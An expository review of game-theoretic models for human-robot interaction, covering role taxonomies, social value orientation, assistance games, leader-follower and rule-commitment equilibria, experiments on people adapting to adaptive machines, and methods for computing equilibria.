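Co-activity corresponds roughly to $w = 0$, collaboration to a positive $w$ and competition to a negative $w$. Jarrassé and colleagues reserve the word "cooperation" for the asymmetric behaviours, in which the players have different roles from the start. They add a sixth behaviour, mutual assistance, for partners who help each other because they expect to meet again.

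In the load example, the two asymmetric behaviours lead to very different total costs. If the person keeps the cost $c_H$ and the robot acts as a slave that minimises $(x-1)^2$, the robot pushes with a force of 1, the person pushes with 0, and the load ends up exactly where the person wants it. The person's own cost is 0 and the robot's is 2. This total is higher than when both were self-interested, because the robot's cost rises by more than the person's falls. If the robot instead acts as a teacher that minimises $(x-1)^2 + r^2$, both push with 1/3, the load ends up at 2/3, and the total is 0.78.

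A robot that does all the work is desirable in most factories, but it defeats the purpose of rehabilitation because, as Jarrassé and colleagues note, stroke survivors improve only when they actively try to move. A robot that minimises its own effort lets patients do as much as they can and provides only the help they still need.

Jarrassé and colleagues simulated two people rigidly attached to a mass that they have to move two metres along a line. In the master-slave case, the slave's effort, measured as squared force added up over time, is 2.7 times the master's. In the education case, the teacher's effort is 0.75 times that of a hard-working student but 3.59 times that of a lazy one. When the two people have different targets and neither takes account of the other, the movement takes over 20% longer than in the other cases, and at the end they are still pushing against each other with about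 half a newton. These ratios depend on the weights chosen for the simulations, so they illustrate the cost functions and don't measure how people behave.

The taxonomy classifies some robots in unexpected ways. "Cobots", short for collaborative robots, count as slaves because they follow the operator's movements. An arm-wrestling robot that once beat a human opponent was only co-active, because the conflict came from the task and its controller minimised its own error without accounting for the opponent. In 2012, Jarrassé and colleagues found very few robots that collaborated in their sense, by negotiating roles during the task.

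A designer can also start from a task and use the taxonomy to choose the robot's role. Training an athlete with a robot is an interactive task, because neither party could do its part alone. The robot should not work against the athlete, which rules out competition, and the two have different jobs, which rules out collaboration. The athlete has to do the work, so the robot should be a teacher rather than a slave.

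Jarrassé and colleagues also point out that the costs of collaboration and competition differ only by a sign, and suggest that this may be why people switch so easily between the two. The algebra alone doesn't justify that suggestion, because a small change in a formula need not be a small change for a person. In the load example, changing the sign of $w$ from 1 to −1 multiplies the total cost by five. Jarrassé and colleagues built the taxonomy from the top down because few experiments were then available. More recent work has begun to test its categories against each other. For example, *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* treats co-activity and leader-follower behaviour as rival hypotheses about pairs of people.

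### Social value orientation

Psychologists have their own measure of how much someone cares about another's outcome, called *social value orientation*. It is usually an angle $\theta$, which gives each player $i$ the cost

$$J_i = \cos\theta_i\; c_i + \sin\theta_i\; c_{-i}$$

where $c_{-i}$ is the other player's cost. Dividing by $\cos\theta_i$ doesn't change what the player does, so for angles between −90° and 90° this is the same as a weight $w_i = \tan\theta_i$. An angle of 0 is self-interest and 45° weighs both costs equally. At 90° the player cares only about the other's cost, and at −90° only about making it as high as possible. According to Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, the idea entered robotics in 2019, when Schwarting and colleagues estimated drivers' angles from how they merged and turned left, and used them to predict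 what the drivers would do next.

The angle can differ between the players, and it allows weights above 1, where helpfulness starts to be counterproductive. At about 63°, the weight is 2. In the load example, the person then pushes towards the robot's target with a force of 2/7, while the robot pushes towards the person's target with a force of 5/7. They are working against each other again, and the sum of their own costs is 1.10, almost the same as under self-interest.

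Calderone and Oishi found a worse problem in games with quadratic costs, where the equilibrium solves a set of linear equations like the pair for $h$ and $r$. At certain angles these equations have no solution, and near those angles the equilibrium actions become very large. This can happen even when both players are trying to help.

A person and a robot passing in a corridor show why. Let $p$ and $q$ be their sideways positions in metres. The person would like to walk at 0.1 and the robot at −0.1, but both also benefit from being further apart:

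$$c_H = (p-0.1)^2 - \tfrac13(p-q)^2, \qquad c_R = (q+0.1)^2 - \tfrac13(p-q)^2$$

With the same weight $w$ on each other's cost, the gap between them at equilibrium is

$$p - q = \frac{0.6}{1-2w}$$

Self-interested walkers leave a gap of 0.6 metres. At $w = 0.25$ the gap is 1.2 metres, and at $w = 0.4$ it is 3 metres, which is wider than many corridors. At $w = 0.5$ there is no equilibrium. At $w = 1$ the gap is −0.6 metres, so each walker has crossed to the other's side. This happens because each player's step to the side makes a further step by the other more valuable. Under self-interest, when one moves a centimetre further out, the other's best response is to move half a centimetre further out, so the adjustments die away. At $w = 0.5$ the best response is a full centimetre, so the adjustments continue without shrinking.

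The cost function is part of the explanation here, because it rewards distance without limit, whereas a real walker gains nothing from a gap of 3 metres over one of 2. But Calderone and Oishi also found unbounded equilibria in games where each player's cost, taken alone, is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. They describe the problem as quite common in their examples. In one of these, two simulated vehicles cross paths and try to keep their distance. With equal weights, the paths stay close to the self-interested ones at $w$ of about 0.4 but become unbounded near 0.78 and again near 1.56.

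A designer who gradually raises the robot's $w$ to make it more considerate could accidentally reach one of these values. The designer could find them beforehand by solving the game over the whole range of weights and looking for sudden jumps in the actions.

### What a common cost guarantees

A common cost has a single lowest value, though several plans may reach it. In the load game with $w=1$, only one plan reaches it because the total cost is bowl-shaped. Two carriers moving a table around a pillar can pass it on either side at the same cost, but only if they both choose the same side.

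A shared cost also helps when only one player knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this case as a Markov game in which the human and the robot receive identical rewards, but only the human knows the reward function. Both know the prior probability of each possible reward function. Because the robot's reward depends on the human's true preferences, the robot benefits from learning them and the human benefits from teaching them. The designer doesn't need to program teaching or learning as a separate goal.

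Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a partially observable MDP. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a list of instructions, one for each preference the person might have. The person follows the instruction that matches their own preference. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and the person's preference is a hidden part of the state. This works because the person and the robot have identical rewards. If the rewards differed, the person might gain by following the instruction for a preference they didn't have.

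Researchers now often call these models *assistance games*. Until recently they could solve only small ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier work as limited to small grid worlds with about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals. No robot could keep a separate probability for each of them, so the method uses techniques for large games and models of how people act. This removes much of the doubt about whether assistance games can grow beyond toy problems, but it still assumes that the robot has no interests apart from the person's.

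That assumption needs care when the designer writes the shared cost. In the load example, if the shared cost is the person's $c_H$, the best joint plan is for the robot to push with 1 and the person with 0, as in the master-slave case, because $c_H$ has no term for the robot's effort. If the shared cost is $c_H + c_R$, both push with 0.2. Both versions are fully cooperative. The shared cost has to include anything the robot ought to protect, such as its battery or the radiator under the window.

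Even with identical cost functions, the players can fail because each is wrong about how the other acts. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) studies this problem when people show a robot what they want. A literal person acts without thinking about what the robot will infer, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that are easy to interpret. The robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it expects.

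Suppose that a person wants to move a table either to the near wall or to the far wall, with equal probability, and starts by tugging it gently or hard. A literal person tugs gently for the near wall, and for the far wall tugs gently half the time and hard half the time. The robot can then go to either wall or stop and ask. Asking costs both of them 1, and going to the wrong wall costs both of them 6. After a gentle tug from a literal person, there is a 1/3 chance that they want the far wall. Going to the near wall would cost 2 on average, so a literal robot asks. A pedagogic person, who knows this, always tugs hard for the far wall. A pedagogic robot therefore takes a gentle tug to mean the near wall and goes there without asking. The average costs are:

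| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic person | 0.5 | 0 |

The worst result comes from a robot that reads more into a tug than the person meant. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves that in any game with identical payoffs, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. If both start out literal, making the person pedagogic can't raise the cost, because a pedagogic person plays a best response to the literal robot. Making the robot pedagogic instead can't lower the cost, because the literal robot was already the best response to the literal person. If the designer can't tell which kind of person the robot will work with, the literal robot is the safer choice, though it will sometimes ask an unnecessary question.

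People can also be wrong about the cost function. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the two players receive identical rewards over several rounds, but only the robot knows the true rewards at the start. The person may start with wrong values and learns some of the right ones during play. The robot plans with the person's current beliefs as the state of the game. Its best plan may be to accept a poor result in an early round if that shows the person an option they had undervalued.

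### What a zero-sum game guarantees

A robot that plans as if the person were an opponent limits its cost whatever the person does. If the cost of its plan is at most 1 under the person's most damaging actions, it is at most 1 under any other actions they might take.

The guarantee applies to the cost over which the game is played, which at $w=-1$ is the difference between $c_H$ and $c_R$. In the load example, a robot with $w=-1$ pushes with −1 regardless of what the person does. This keeps its own cost at least 1 below the person's, but never less than 1. To limit its own cost, the robot has to minimise $c_R$ and treat the person as maximising $c_R$. This corresponds to a social value orientation of 0° for the robot and −90° for the person, who in this model has no goals of their own.

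Whether such a game has a single value can depend on whether the players can randomise. In one example, the person can push with any force between −1 and 1 and tries to maximise the robot's cost, $x^2 + r^2$. If the robot commits first, its best force is 0, and the person then pushes with full force in either direction, making the robot's cost 1. If the person commits first, say to a force of 1, the robot responds with −1/2 and its cost is only 1/2. The game's *upper* value is therefore 1 and its *lower* value is 1/2. If the person can push with full force in a direction chosen by coin toss, the robot can't bring its expected cost below 1, so the two values are equal when randomisation is allowed.

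Christie and Losey build a planner around the upper value in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*. They argue that a robot that wants a guarantee has to plan as if it commits first and the person then responds in the way that is worst for the robot. Finding this plan exactly takes too long for a moving robot. Their planner first solves a simplified game with linear motion and quadratic costs, which is quick, and then improves the solution by random search. An inner loop makes small changes to the person's simulated actions and mostly keeps those that raise the robot's cost, while an outer loop changes the robot's plan and mostly keeps the changes that lower it. Because the number of tries is limited, the search may miss the worst case, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

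A robot that prepares for anything a person could physically do tends to keep away from people altogether. Christie and Losey therefore let the designer set a *safety margin*, which limits how far the simulated opponent can depart from the robot's prediction of what the person will do.

In the load example, suppose the robot predicts that the person will push with 2/3. With no margin, it responds with −1/3. With a margin of 1/3, it prepares for a person who pushes with 1, and responds with −1/2. The robot's costs are:

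| | Person pushes with 2/3 | Person pushes with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No margin, $r = -\tfrac13$ | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Margin of 1/3, $r = -\tfrac12$ | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Caution raises the robot's cost by about 0.06 when the prediction is right and lowers it by the same amount in the worst case, when the person pushes with full force. If these were the only two possibilities, caution would lower the average cost only if people pushed with full force more than half the time. A designer might still want it for safety, where one bad outcome matters more than the average.

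Christie and Losey saw the same trade-off in simulations of a robot moving among one to ten people. As they widened the margin, the robot had fewer collisions but took longer paths. They also tested predictions that assumed the wrong kind of person, and found that collisions were generally lowest when the prediction matched the person's behaviour. When the robot expected people to follow it around, it avoided them more and was worse at reaching its goal. The margin protects only against behaviour that falls within it, and the designer still has to centre it on some prediction.

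In their experiment, 24 people walked around a room collecting blocks to build a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. Each person spent five minutes with the new planner and five with an earlier one that relies on the simplified game throughout. With the new planner, the drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often, and people rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed more circuits, though that difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.14$).

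These results are encouraging for the search method. They are weaker evidence on whether a robot should model people as opponents, because the comparison was with another game-solving planner. Nobody was trying to obstruct the drone, and a planner that assumed people were mildly cooperative, which the experiment did not include, might have done as well with fewer detours.

### Whether one scale is enough

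Between full cooperation and pure conflict, an equilibrium need not minimise the players' total cost or a player's worst-case cost. At the self-interested equilibrium of the load game, the total cost is 1.11, though the minimum is 0.60, and the robot's force of −1/3 doesn't minimise its worst-case cost. The equilibrium also isn't the average of the solutions to the common and conflict parts. The common part gives forces of 0.2 and 0.2, and the conflict part gives 1 and −1. These average to 0.6 and −0.4, but the equilibrium forces are 0.67 and −0.33.

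The single weight $w$ also assumes that the two players are equally considerate. Giving them separate weights $w_H$ and $w_R$ changes the position of the load to

$$x = \frac{1+w_R}{3+w_H+w_R}$$

The average of the two players' weights does not determine where the load ends up or how they divide the work. Suppose the average is 0.5. If both players have a weight of 0.5, the load ends up at 0.375 and the total cost is 0.73. If the robot has a weight of 1 and the person 0, the load ends up at 0.5, the robot doesn't push, and the total cost is 0.75. If the person has a weight of 1 and the robot 0, the load ends up at 0.25, the person pushes with twice the robot's force in the opposite direction, and the total cost is 0.94.

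Two weights are still too few to describe a teacher, who counts the student's error but not the student's effort. To cover every role in the taxonomy, each player needs four weights, for its own error and effort and for its partner's error and effort. Only the ratios of these weights matter, so each player has three free parameters and the pair has six. Few data sets from human-robot experiments would determine all six, which is a good reason to start with $w$ and add weights only when the task requires them. A rehabilitation robot clearly needs separate weights for error and effort, but a robot that passes people in a corridor may not.

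The weights do not specify what each player expects the other to do, so the person and robot carrying the table could still settle on the wall even after the robot adopted the person's costs. To reach the window, they need a signal, a convention, or a rule about who decides first.

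## Choosing who commits to what: Nash, leader-follower and policy-level solutions

Whoever commits first gets their preferred spot for the table, so a rule about who decides first would settle where it goes. The order also matters in the load game, even though it has only one Nash equilibrium. To determine an outcome, the designer has to specify the two cost functions, who commits, and whether that player commits to a single action or to a rule for responding to the other player.

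### Leading and following with the load

Suppose both players are self-interested ($w=0$). The person's best response to the robot's force is $h=(1-r)/2$, and the robot's best response to the person's force is $r=-h/2$. At the Nash equilibrium, the person's cost is 0.89 and the robot's is 0.22.

Now suppose the robot commits to a force first, and the person feels it before choosing theirs. The person's best response leaves the load at $(1+r)/2$, so the robot's cost is

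$$c_R = \Big(\frac{1+r}{2}\Big)^2 + r^2$$

If the robot commits first, its cost is lowest at $r=-\tfrac15$. The person then pushes with $\tfrac35$, and the costs are 0.72 for the person and 0.20 for the robot. If the person commits first, the robot's best response leaves the load at $h/2$. The person's cost, $(h/2-1)^2+h^2$, is lowest at $h=\tfrac25$, and the costs are 0.80 for the person and 0.08 for the robot.

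Either player does better by leading than at the Nash equilibrium. A leader can never do worse than at the Nash equilibrium when the follower has exactly one best response to each action, because the leader could commit to its Nash action and get the Nash outcome. But each player would rather follow than lead, because following lowers the person's cost from 0.80 to 0.72 and the robot's from 0.20 to 0.08.

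At the Nash equilibrium, each player's force is already the best response to the other's, so a player loses almost nothing by pushing slightly less. The other player, now facing a weaker push, also pushes less, and the first player gains more from this than it lost. The leader therefore pushes less than it would at the Nash equilibrium. The follower gains even more than the leader, because it faces a weaker push and still plays its own best response.

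In the doorway example, if one player commits to going, the other's best response is to wait. The leader loses nothing and the follower loses 1, so each would rather lead. Leading is therefore better when firmness makes the other player yield, but following can be better when firmness makes them resist.

The leader's commitment has to be binding. When the robot pushes with the leader's force of −0.2 and the person answers with 0.6, the robot could lower its cost from 0.20 to 0.18 by switching to −0.3. A planner that starts at the leader's force but recomputes it every tenth of a second, taking the person's current force as fixed, will make that switch. The person will then push harder, and the two will drift back to the Nash equilibrium.

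### Committing to a rule

A player can also commit to a rule that gives its response to anything the other player might do. If the leader chooses the rule that is best for itself, the outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

For example, the robot could commit to $r=-h$, which cancels every push. The load then stays at 0 whatever the person does, so the person's best choice is not to waste effort pushing. The robot's cost is 0, and the person's is 1, which is more than the person's cost at the Nash equilibrium.

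The person could do the same to the robot with the rule $h=2-2r$. The load would end up at $2-r$, and the robot's cost, $(2-r)^2+r^2$, would be lowest at $r=1$. The robot would then move the load to the person's target while the person did nothing.

| Who commits, and to what | $h$ | $r$ | Position $x$ | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
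| The robot, to a force | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| The person, to a force | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| The robot, to the rule $r=-h$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The person, to the rule $h=2-2r$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Both rules rest on a threat that the leader never has to carry out. If the robot refused to push, the person's rule would require a force of 2, which would send the load well past the person's own target and cost them 5. This threat is hard to believe. The robot's threat is milder. If the person pushed with ½ anyway, cancelling the push would cost the robot 0.25, whereas its best response would cost 0.125. A robot can also commit more credibly than a person, because its designer can fix the rule in software. The person still has to find out what the rule is, usually by trying different actions.

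### A game that separates the solutions

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game to find out which of these solutions people reach with a machine that adapts to them. Chasnov and colleagues published the study in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The person chooses a number $h$ by moving a cursor, and a computer program chooses a number $m$. Their costs are

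$$c_H = \tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$$

The person's cost falls to zero only at $h=0.1$, $m=0.7$, and the machine's only at $h=0$, $m=0$, so their aims are different but not opposite. The fractions look arbitrary because Chasnov and colleagues chose the locations of the solutions first, then worked out costs that would produce them.

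At the Nash equilibrium, both players' best-response equations hold at once:

$$h = \tfrac13m-\tfrac{2}{15}, \qquad m = h$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\tfrac23h=-\tfrac{2}{15}$, so both actions are −0.2.

If the person leads, they know that the machine will respond with $m=h$. Putting this into the person's cost gives

$$c_H(h,h)=\tfrac25h^2-\tfrac{4}{25}h+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

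which is lowest at $h=0.2$. Both actions are then 0.2. The machine responds in the same way as at the Nash equilibrium, but the person now takes that response into account.

The machine can also lead. By committing to a single action, the best it can do is $m=-0.08$. The person responds with −0.16, and the machine's cost is 0.016. It can get all the way to zero by committing to a rule of the form $m=Lh$, where the slope $L$ is how far the machine moves for each unit the person moves. Under this rule the person's cost becomes

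$$c_H(h,Lh) = \Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{L}{3}+\tfrac{7L^2}{30}\Big)h^2+\Big(\tfrac{2}{15}-\tfrac{22L}{75}\Big)h+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

When $L=\tfrac{5}{11}$, the second bracket is zero and the first is positive, so the person's cost is lowest at $h=0$ and rises if they move the cursor either way. They therefore stay at 0, and so does the machine.

The remaining, less familiar solution is the *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. A *conjecture* is a player's belief about how the other's action will change when its own does. In this equilibrium, each player acts optimally given its conjecture, and each conjecture matches how the other player really responds. Both players therefore predict each other's responses correctly, whereas a Nash player takes the other's action as given, and in a Stackelberg game only the leader predicts the other's response.

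The machine can reach this equilibrium by repeatedly revising its rule. Suppose it starts with $m=h$. A person who knows this will act according to $h=0.24-0.2m$, so the machine can conclude that raising $m$ by one unit lowers $h$ by 0.2. If the person kept to that line, the machine's best rule would be $m=\tfrac76h$, and its cost would fall slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But the person adjusts to the new rule, and the machine's cost rises to 0.031. Further revisions bring the rule's slope to about 1.35 and the machine's cost to 0.043. Each revision is a best response to the person's previous behavior, but it leaves the machine worse off because the person then responds to the new rule.

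| Solution | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine commits to $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues note that only the last of these outcomes is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player's cost can fall without the other's rising. At $h=0.1$ and $m=0.15$, for example, the person's cost is 0.071 and the machine's is 0.006, so both do better than when the person leads. The machine could bring about this outcome by committing to a suitable rule, but the rule $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ gives it a lower cost.

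### What people did

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments with 20 people each, recruited online. No one took part in more than one. Participants saw a black bar whose height showed their current cost, and the instructions told them to keep it as small as possible. They could not see the machine's action. The experiments differed mainly in how the machine adapted.

**Adapting the action.** In one experiment the machine used gradient descent, which means changing $m$ in small steps in whichever direction lowers its cost. Sixty times a second, it moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its current action towards the person's:

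$$m \leftarrow m-\alpha(m-h)$$

Each participant did 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven adaptation rates. The machine stayed at −0.2 at the lowest rate, $\alpha=0$, and copied the person immediately at the highest, $\alpha=1$.

People's typical actions moved from the Nash equilibrium at the lowest rate to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the highest. At the lowest rate, they did not differ significantly from the Nash equilibrium ($P=0.20$) but did so from the Stackelberg one. At the highest rate, they did not differ significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium ($P=0.49$) but did so from the Nash one.

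The rate determines what a person can learn by trying things out. At $\alpha=0.003$, the machine takes almost four seconds to close half the gap between its action and the person's. Someone who moves the cursor and checks the bar immediately sees the effect of the move while the machine is nearly still. At $\alpha=1$, the bar already includes the machine's response.

Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not have happened if people had also done gradient descent while treating the machine's action as fixed, because changing the speeds would not then change where the two players settle. So people did take the machine's response into account, but they need not have known it. In the simulation that accompanies the experiment, the person only makes small changes, waits to see the resulting cost, and moves in the better direction.

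The result at the lowest rate is weaker evidence for the Nash equilibrium than it sounds. The experimenters fixed the machine at −0.2 instead of letting it reach that value by playing against the person, so people found the best response to a constant.

**Estimating the person's response.** In another experiment, the machine followed a rule and revised it as described above. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in ten pairs. Within each pair, the machine used the same slope but added a small constant to its action in one trial. The machine estimated the person's response by dividing the change in $h$ between the two trials by the change in $m$, then adopted the best rule for that estimate.

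The slopes moved as predicted. By the last pair, the person's slope and the machine's slope both differed significantly from their starting values but not from their values at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium ($P=0.31$ and $P=0.13$). The actions moved toward their predicted values but fell short, and the remaining difference was significant ($P=0.02$). The costs in the table imply that the change favoured the person at the machine's expense.

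**Adapting the rule to lower the machine's cost.** In the remaining experiment the machine again played a rule $m=Lh$, starting with $L=1$, in ten pairs of trials. This time the slope $L$ differed slightly between the two trials in a pair. The machine compared its own cost in the two trials and changed $L$ in the direction that lowered that cost. It used neither the person's cost function nor an estimate of how the person would respond.

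The actions shifted from the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium towards the machine's optimum at zero. The final actions differed significantly from the starting point but not from the optimum ($P=0.07$ for the person's action and $P=0.06$ for the machine's). The machine's final cost was not significantly above zero ($P=0.07$). But the final slopes differed significantly from both their starting and predicted values.

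Part of this gap probably comes from stopping early. If a person responded perfectly and the machine measured its costs without error, the same update would lower the slope from 1 to about 0.47 by the tenth pair, still slightly above the target of $\tfrac{5}{11}$, or about 0.45.

The evidence that the actions reached the optimum is also weaker than one would expect from the stated 20 participants. In this kind of test, dividing the $t$ statistic by the effect size gives the square root of the number of values. Applying this to the preprint's figures for this experiment gives nine or ten values. A test on so few could easily miss a real difference from zero, and the $P$ values are already close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The small number of values matters little for the evidence that the actions shifted away from the starting point, because that shift is large.

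Chasnov and colleagues got the same outcome when they started the machine with $L=0$ and when they moved its optimum to each of nine points in a small grid. The grid test matters because zero was the middle of the browser window, where people might have left the cursor anyway. All three experiments also gave similar shifts with non-quadratic cost functions.

### Speed as a choice of leader

How quickly a robot reacts can determine who leads, even if the designer did not intend it. If the robot tracks the person's force almost instantly, the person can learn how it will respond and lead, but they have less chance to learn this if it adapts slowly. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) follows up this effect and also varies what people see. One display shows only their current cost, and another shows a small heat map of the costs around it. The outcome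 can change with the display, so a game's predictions may not carry over to a robot that gives people different feedback.

Isa (2024) simulated the same type of game, but the simulated person chose 64 numbers and the machine chose 128. Slow adaptation again led towards the Nash equilibrium and fast adaptation towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. This suggests that the mathematics does not require each player to choose only a single number. The simulated person used an algorithm to estimate which way to move, so the result is not evidence that people could cope with 64 numbers.

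### When the robot's aims differ from the person's

The rule-adapting experiment shows that a person can respond well to a machine and still be steered by it. The participants did close to the best they could given the rule, but the machine had chosen the rule. A designer who checked only whether people had stopped adjusting could not tell the Nash equilibrium, the human-led equilibrium and the machine's optimum apart, although the person's cost at these points is 0.144, 0.080 and 0.096 respectively.

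A better check is to change the machine's rule and see whether people can lower their cost. In this game, switching from $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ to $m=h$ would let the person lower their cost from 0.096 to 0.080. It would also raise the machine's cost from 0 to 0.020, so a machine that minimises only its own cost would never switch.

Steering can leave the person better or worse off than simultaneous play would. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, it lowers the person's cost by a third in Chasnov and colleagues' game and raises it by 12% in the load example. Whether it harms the person depends on the two cost functions and on what would have happened without steering, so a designer has to work out both.

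The same method could serve the person if the designer chose the machine's cost to do so. Chasnov and colleagues suggest using it for exoskeletons and other assistive devices, where the machine's cost might be the wearer's energy use. A rehabilitation robot could similarly look for a rule that makes active effort the patient's best choice. For machines with conflicting aims, Chasnov and colleagues say limits on the algorithms may be necessary to protect people's safety, autonomy and well-being.

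People might also learn to resist. A person who understood that the machine was adjusting its rule to lower its own cost could deliberately act so that unwelcome rules raised that cost. The machine could in turn plan for this, and so on. Chasnov and colleagues did not see this happen and suggest that limited computing resources on both sides may be the reason. But their participants had little opportunity to try, because they saw only one bar for 20 seconds at a time and could not see the machine's action.

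That hidden action is one of several reasons not to apply the results directly to robots. A person carrying a table can see and feel the robot's response, and may dislike being steered so much that they push back, even when that takes effort. The experimenters also gave people their cost function, so the results support the claim that people can find the best response to a rule when they have a clear cost to minimise. They don't show what people want from a robot. Each player controlled a single number, in sessions of 10 to 14 minutes, which leaves out most of what makes a physical task difficult.

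### Which solution suits which robot

The Nash equilibrium is the natural choice when both players act at once and neither can commit, as when two people push on the same object. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* calls it the central concept for understanding stable interaction between agents. Some direct evidence for it comes from movement tasks. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) found in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* that pairs of people mostly ended up at Nash solutions, and *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes "apparent Nash equilibria" between people and an assistive robot.

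One objection to the Nash equilibrium is that it assumes too much knowledge. Jarrassé and colleagues define it as a steady state in which each player is assumed to know the other's equilibrium strategy. People can sometimes reach this state by trial and error, as they do in the load example if they keep adjusting to each other, but a short encounter may end first.

A game may also have several Nash equilibria. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* has the designer specify a global cost, then searches for the equilibrium that minimises it. In a simulated motorway merge, changing the weights in this cost produces different equilibria for the same cars, ranging from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one. Although the method makes the choice of equilibrium explicit, all the players have to choose the same one. Robots can share a global cost in advance, but a person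 who meets one on the road doesn't know that cost and may be following an equilibrium that suits them better.

The same paper's example of unfair Stackelberg models is driving, where they can make one vehicle overly aggressive and the others overly conservative. This criticism holds for merging and doorways, where the leader's commitment forces the other to yield, but not for leader-follower models in general. When the robot leads in the load example, the person's cost falls from 0.89 to 0.72, and the robot's falls by much less. When the person leads in Chasnov and colleagues' game, the machine's cost is the same as at the Nash equilibrium. Who benefits depends on the game, so a designer who worries about fairness should compare the costs in the one at hand.

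Accuracy is a more serious concern. A robot-led model is appropriate if the robot can commit to an action and the person observes that commitment before acting. A large vehicle that has already started to pull out meets both conditions, but a robot known to stop whenever someone steps in front of it does not, even if its planner models it as the leader.

A person-led model suits tools and assistive devices that should do what the person wants within safe limits. The robot only needs to compute a best response, but the person has to learn what that response is. A robot that always responds by giving way can also end up waiting at a doorway while ten people in a row go through.

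Consistent conjectural variations are more realistic when both players have time to learn how the other responds. But the robot has to estimate the slope of the person's response, which means deliberately varying its own behaviour. In Chasnov and colleagues' game, this more than doubles the machine's cost compared with copying the person. A designer should therefore calculate the outcome of this kind of learning before building it into a robot.

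Committing to a rule gives the robot the most influence over the outcome. It works best when the same person uses the robot repeatedly, because the person needs time to discover the rule and the robot needs time to improve it. The choice of the robot's cost function also matters most in this solution, because the person's cost enters only through their responses.

Before relying on any of these models, the designer should ask what happens if the person is using a different one. Suppose both players in the load example act as leaders. The person pushes with 0.4 and the robot with −0.2, which happens to be the outcome when the person leads, and both do better than at the Nash equilibrium. If both lead at the doorway, they collide, and each has a loss of 10. If both follow, each waits for the other, and with one step left each has a loss of 6. A robot at a doorway therefore needs to show what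 it is about to do early enough for the person to respond, and to be able to stop if they don't.

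## Computing a solution

Every example so far took only a few lines of algebra to solve. A real task has many more steps and states, and a robot working beside a person has to finish its calculation before the situation changes. Exact methods exist for small finite games and for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but for most other games designers have to approximate the solution.

### Backward induction

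If there are finitely many states, actions and steps, the designer can work backwards from the last step. At that step, each state has an ordinary table of costs. The designer finds an equilibrium of each table and records each player's cost at that equilibrium. One step earlier, each entry is the immediate cost plus the recorded cost of the state that follows. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) describes this as solving the game from right to left.

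In the doorway example, if the designer chooses the randomised equilibrium at every step, waiting together with two steps left costs each player 5. If each goes with probability $p$, going costs $10p$ and waiting costs $p + 5(1-p)$. The two costs are equal at $p = 0.36$, where both are 3.57. With three steps left, the cost is 3.37. As the number of steps left grows, the cost approaches $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16, and each player's probability of going approaches 0.32.

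Every state needs its own table at every step, so the work grows with the number of states. A person and a robot on a floor of 20 by 20 squares have 160,000 joint positions. If each can also have any of 25 velocities, there are 100 million joint states. Policies that depend on the whole history take even more work to compute. MIT's notes handle them by unrolling the game into a tree, which has over a million complete histories when each player has two actions and the game lasts ten steps.

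Even a single table can be hard to solve if the players have many actions. One method tries every pair of action sets that the two players might randomise over. There are 9 pairs when each player has two actions, and over a million when each has ten. Faster methods exist, but finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find one in reasonable time. Finding the equilibrium with the lowest total cost is NP-hard, which most experts consider worse. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves that approximating a stationary equilibrium of a discounted game with many states is also PPAD-complete.

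These results concern the worst case. A robot that chooses between going and waiting can solve its tables instantly, and it will run out of memory for states long before any one table becomes too hard to solve.

### When value iteration never settles

If a game has no fixed last step, the natural approach is value iteration, which repeats the backward step until the costs stop changing. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) notes that this works for MDPs, zero-sum Markov games and team games, but shows by construction that existing versions cannot find stationary equilibria in some general-sum games.

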